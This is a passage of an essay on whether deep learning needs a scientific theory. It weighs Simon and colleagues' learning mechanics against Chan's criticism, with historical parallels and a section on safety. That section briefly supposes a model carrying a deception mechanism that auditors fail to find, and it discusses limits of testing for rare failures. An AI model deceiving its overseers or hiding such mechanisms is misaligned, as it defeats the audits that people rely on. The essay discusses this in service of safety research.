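| Comprehensive | A single account of training, internal representations and final weights |
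| Intuitive | Simple insight in preference to technical complexity |
| Useful | Less tuning, better choice of data and a foundation for safety work |
| Humble | Clear limits on where the theory applies |

Existing work meets some of these demands. The central flow of Cohen and colleagues is mathematical and predictive, and its limits are clear, but it is not yet fundamental because it does not explain why sharpness rises. The demand for a comprehensive theory seems furthest from being met. Simon and colleagues say that no unified framework exists for networks that are nonlinear in both their data and their weights, a class that includes every network people use.

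Their list of ten open problems, which they expect theorists to solve within a decade, makes the program easier to judge. One problem is to predict the exponents of scaling laws before anyone measures them. They call this a decisive test for any theory of scaling laws. It is a good test because a theorist cannot adjust the explanation to fit a number that nobody has measured.

### Objections and replies

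Simon and colleagues anticipate the objection that competent people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. They reply that large successful networks are recent, that many more researchers now study them, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. They also think theorists now have a better way to work, because they can quickly check an idea against an experiment.

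This explains why there is no theory yet, but it would be just as true if there were never going to be one. A record of predictions would be a better reply. In a comment on Hoogland's *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'* (2023), Ege Erdil complained that such theories had mostly been "ex-post rationalizations" of what practitioners had already seen. μP was already an exception when he wrote this, but a theory about to mature should produce such exceptions regularly.

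Simon and colleagues answer the objection that large language models are too complicated for theory by arguing that theorists can understand parts of a system before the whole. They call the results "local theories". One uses the neural tangent kernel to estimate which training examples were responsible for a model's output. They also count scaling laws as local theories, although researchers found these laws by measurement.

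Simon went further in an interview with Imbue, an AI company that supports his work. Large laboratories have teams that measure how the best value of each hyperparameter changes as a model grows, and he called this an early form of theory. Such a team might find an exponent of about two and hand the problem to a theorist, who can often explain why it is two.

The largest developers already depend on measured regularities, so if these count as theory, the claim that progress needs theory is true but not very interesting. Little of the field's progress has needed a theory that derives such regularities from the rules of training. Theorists and engineers therefore disagree partly about what "theory" means. The distinction still matters in practice, because a derivation can show when a fitted curve will stop working.

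Another objection is that the field needs a theory of data. Simon and colleagues reply that it needs both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how networks learn that structure. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review*, Chan's response to their paper, described how little theory of data exists. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a principled way to work that out from only a loss function for each task.

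The commenter argued that language models can generalize only because their training data and their later tasks share some structure. Chan answered that the learner matters too, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. He also asked why a theory of data should be useful in practice if a theory of learning has not been. The point about the rock supports Simon and colleagues, who want to study the learner and the data together.

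The last objection is that AI will work out how AI works before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will probably come from people working with AI and not from AI alone, and that people who oversee AI will want a theory they can understand. Chan finds this their weakest answer, largely because he doubts that present theory is useful. The prediction about people working with AI also looks less likely than it did in April 2026, because AI agents have since solved the Navier–Stokes problem and open questions in learning theory. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says AI systems increasingly help to build their own successors. The argument about oversight is stronger. If AI does more of the research, people have more to oversee, and a theory that only the AI can follow would not help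 them much.

### How far Chan's criticism goes

Chan concludes that Simon and colleagues make a strong case that there will be some theory, but a weaker one that it will be useful or broad. He thinks learning mechanics would describe important aspects of training, but even if it met all its supporters' hopes, it would fall short of the "scientific theory of deep learning" in the paper's title. He still likes the paper because it states its case clearly enough for others to challenge.

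Dmitry Vaintrob, who works on such theories, objected in the comments on *The paper that killed deep learning theory* that critics expect too much too soon. He thinks a theory explains only tiny fractions of what people observe until enough of its parts are in place. As an example, he imagined people before the Second World War who feared that the sun would destroy the earth and had only the physics of their day. He thinks a critic who told them they were on the wrong track because none of their tools explained the sun even approximately would have misunderstood how theory develops.

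Chan replied that those physicists had known a great deal, including what the sun was made of and how it produced its energy. They also had statistical laws connecting the mass, brightness and temperature of stars, and candidates for what the sun would eventually become. In deep learning, scaling laws resemble the statistical laws about stars, and infinitely wide networks may be a rough equivalent of the candidates for the sun's eventual state. But the field has only a rudimentary idea of how training produces capable systems, which is the equivalent of how the sun produces its energy.

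Vaintrob accepted the corrections to his history. His general point is still sound, but it could be used to defend a failing theory as well as a young one, because both explain little. Predictions are the best way to tell them apart. Chan asks for roughly this when he says that an ambitious theory should offer either a clear new insight or interesting experimental results. He wants much more research on theory, but objects that academics responded to the failure of the older theory by lowering their ambitions until the subject became uninteresting.

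Chan softened part of this soon afterwards. In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, he says he had thought of μP as the achievement of one genius, Greg Yang, but found when he reread the literature that Yang had built on earlier work at Google Brain about how signals pass through random networks. So μP came from a research tradition, which makes further successes more likely. Chan still thinks that a theory which explains why trained networks generalize, why particular designs work and which features a network learns is "far from established".

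Singular learning theory studies how different settings of a model's weights can give the same function. Some commenters thought it had already explained generalization. Others replied that it describes an idealized Bayesian learner, not gradient descent. One of its defenders agreed that it shows how very large models can generalize well but doesn't explain why they actually do.

### Engines and aircraft

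Both sides appeal to the same history. LeCun cited the steam engine and the airplane to show that invention comes before theory. Simon and colleagues cite them to show that the theory that follows is valuable, since thermodynamics explained much more than engines, and aerodynamics led to better aircraft and to an understanding of how birds fly.

The dates support LeCun, since Thomas Newcomen's steam engine began pumping water from a mine in 1712, but Sadi Carnot did not publish his theory of heat engines until 1824, and thermodynamics took its modern form around 1850. Engines improved greatly in between. In the 1760s James Watt found that a model of Newcomen's engine wasted most of its steam reheating the cylinder, which cold water cooled at every stroke. He added a separate vessel to condense the steam, so the cylinder stayed hot. Watt had no general theory of heat engines, but his invention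 was more than trial and error because he had measured where the steam went.

The mines of Cornwall offer a closer parallel to machine learning. From 1811 a monthly publication, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, was in effect a public leaderboard, listing how much water each pumping engine raised per bushel of coal. The economic historian Alessandro Nuvolari describes in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (2004) how engineers compared these figures and shared their designs. Average performance had roughly tripled by the 1840s, and progress had not stalled when thermodynamics arrived.

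The theory did add a limit on what any engine can achieve, which the leaderboard could not provide. An engine that takes in heat at absolute temperature T₁ and gives off the rest at T₂ can turn at most 1 − T₂/T₁ of the heat it takes in into work. With steam at 150°C and a condenser at 40°C, the limit is 1 − 313/423, or 26%. The Cornish engines achieved less than half of this. Engineers could now see how much improvement was possible, and that hotter steam would raise the limit.

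Carnot's theory also led to a new machine, though as with μP, it took experiments to make the idea work. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel set out to build an engine that came as close as possible to the theoretical limit. His original design was impractical, and he spent years changing it by experiment. By 1897 his engine turned about 26% of the heat in its fuel into work, a much larger share than the steam engines of the time did.

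Aircraft and aerodynamics developed side by side. The Wright brothers distrusted the published figures for lift, so in 1901 they tested about 200 small wing shapes in a wind tunnel. They flew in 1903, while mathematicians were still working out the modern theory of lift. Engineers continued to rely on measurement. Walter Vincenti's *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) describes how two Stanford engineers spent ten years from 1916 testing propellers, varying one dimension at a time, because no theory was accurate enough to design from. But in 1935 Adolf Busemann used theory to argue that swept-back wings would reduce drag at supersonic speeds. No aircraft could fly that fast yet, so nobody could have learned this by improving existing ones.

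These examples show that engineers can go a long way without a theory, and that a theory can later lead them in a new direction. They are weak evidence about machine learning because each side picked them to support its case. LeCun's list paired radio with information theory, which came later. If he had paired it with James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, the theory would have come first, since Maxwell's equations implied radio waves more than twenty years before anyone produced them on purpose. People remember steam and flight as stories about theory because a theory arrived, so these cases do not show that every successful technology gets one.

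### Progress since 2017

Since Rahimi's talk, machine learning has kept improving ahead of theory, much as the Cornish engines did. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities recently rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The change came around April 2024, roughly when developers began to concentrate on reinforcement learning and on models that reason at length before they answer. Deep learning had no agreed theory before or after the change.

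Much of the progress came from better methods, not only from larger computers. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put models and benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmarks. They estimated that algorithms became about six times as efficient each year, so a result that takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations one year would take about 10²⁵ the next.

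Jared Kaplan, whose group published the 2020 scaling law, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were ahead of every earlier model.

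Neither finding shows whether people derived the better algorithms from theory or found them by experiment. As Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* explains, researchers usually combine the trend in capabilities with data on training compute to calculate how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better software. In this calculation, "better software" is mostly whatever improvement the extra compute does not explain. It can include gains from a new optimizer, cleaner data or a bug fix.

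Individual methods are more informative. Theorists helped design Muon, and its speedup is valuable but small compared with a sixfold gain every year. μP mainly makes tuning less expensive, and scaling laws came from measurement. Nguyen points out that reinforcement learning has a substantial mathematical theory, and developers did not have to invent its basic methods from scratch. But that theory did not predict how much language models would improve at reasoning, which developers had to find out by training them.

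Most of the improvement in machine learning probably came from experiments, with theory supplying ideas and some of the tools. This is strong evidence that the field can advance without a theory, but much weaker evidence that a theory wouldn't be useful, because nobody knows how fast the field would have moved with a good one or how many expensive training runs it would have avoided.

Even scaling laws, the field's best empirical laws, now cover less of what developers do. They predict the loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan calls this loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

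A theory would help most where trial and error is impractical. In the Imbue interview, Simon compared a large training run to the Golden Gate Bridge, which engineers could not build ten times to find a version that stood up. Engineers can test a small model of a bridge, but the results are useful only if they know how stress and strength change with size. Daniel Kunin, the paper's other lead author, added that a civil engineer designs the bridge itself, while a machine learning engineer designs the training conditions that produce a model. This makes it harder to see how a design choice will affect the final product.

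AI agents could run far more experiments than people can. This may weaken the practical case for theory, since a laboratory that can test thousands of ideas has less need to know in advance which will work. But each test takes computing power, which Kaplan still describes as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Agents that understood their results could use that computing power better, so a theory would still be useful, though less than it is now.

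### Why safety may be different

Nguyen argues that capability and alignment have different requirements. If researchers define general intelligence through tasks they can score, developers can raise the scores without knowing why their methods work. Alignment, the effort to make systems serve the values of their designers or of humanity, also concerns what systems must not do. People have to decide what to forbid and find out whether a system still pursues the intended goals in conditions that differ from its training.

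Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing alone. Suppose testers hold 10,000 randomly chosen conversations with a model and see no serious failure. If the true failure rate were 0.03%, they would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 30,000 failures daily. Failures this rare hardly change the average score, so a capability developer can ignore them, but even one may be unacceptable to someone worried about a catastrophe.

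The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble the real ones. Nguyen notes that researchers have no robust way to tell when an input is too different from the training data for a model to remain reliable. People who want to misuse a model will search for such inputs. He adds that benchmarks don't protect against malicious developers, who can optimize a model towards harmful goals as easily as others optimize it towards good ones.

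Engineers have made other machines safer without a deep theory. Steamboat boilers killed many people in the United States in the early nineteenth century. In 1852 Congress required inspections and pressure tests, and deaths from explosions fell. Thermodynamics, then a new science, contributed little, because inspectors could not use it to find which boiler had a weak plate. A boiler that holds at well above its working pressure will very probably hold in normal use, but nobody knows of an equally simple test for a model that acts on its own in many different situations. Nguyen's argument is therefore convincing for highly capable systems, though less so for an image classifier with one narrow task.

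Even if safety needs understanding, it may need a different kind from the one learning mechanics offers. Chan writes in *Quick Paper Review* that there is "no hope" of using learning mechanics to understand the algorithms a particular network has learned, let alone to audit the network. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and leave the insides of particular networks to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology. They also say that the emerging theory emphasizes accurate predictions about average behavior over worst-case guarantees. That emphasis is sensible for explaining a loss curve, but an average can hide rare, harmful behavior.

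A comment on Chan's review helps explain the difficulty, although the comment was not about safety. Almost any large collection of molecules can behave like a gas, so physicists can predict its pressure without knowing the details. Whether a piece of metal will crack, however, can depend on flaws in that particular piece. If dangerous behavior in networks is more like a crack than like pressure, researchers will not find it with a theory of what networks have in common.

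Simon and colleagues think that learning mechanics could still help indirectly. Researchers who look inside networks rely on assumptions that nobody has fully justified, for example that a network keeps a given feature or mechanism in a few of its parts. Suppose an auditor searches a model for a mechanism that produces deception and finds nothing. This is reassuring if such mechanisms are usually confined to a few parts, but if training can spread them across the whole network, the auditor may have searched in the wrong way. A theory of how training creates these mechanisms could show which is more likely.

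A theory that helped make AI safe would be a real contribution, but so far this is mostly a hope. In the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a reader doubted that μP could lead to a deep understanding relevant to safety, since it only keeps the signals in a network at a stable size. Chan agreed that μP is probably not the main application of theory to safety. Safety is therefore a better reason to seek understanding in general, including through interpretability, than to pursue learning mechanics in particular.

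Developers could also decide to make progress depend on understanding. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached an agreed milestone. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures, though he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Under such an agreement, developers who lacked the required understanding would have to hold capabilities back even if trial and error could still improve them.
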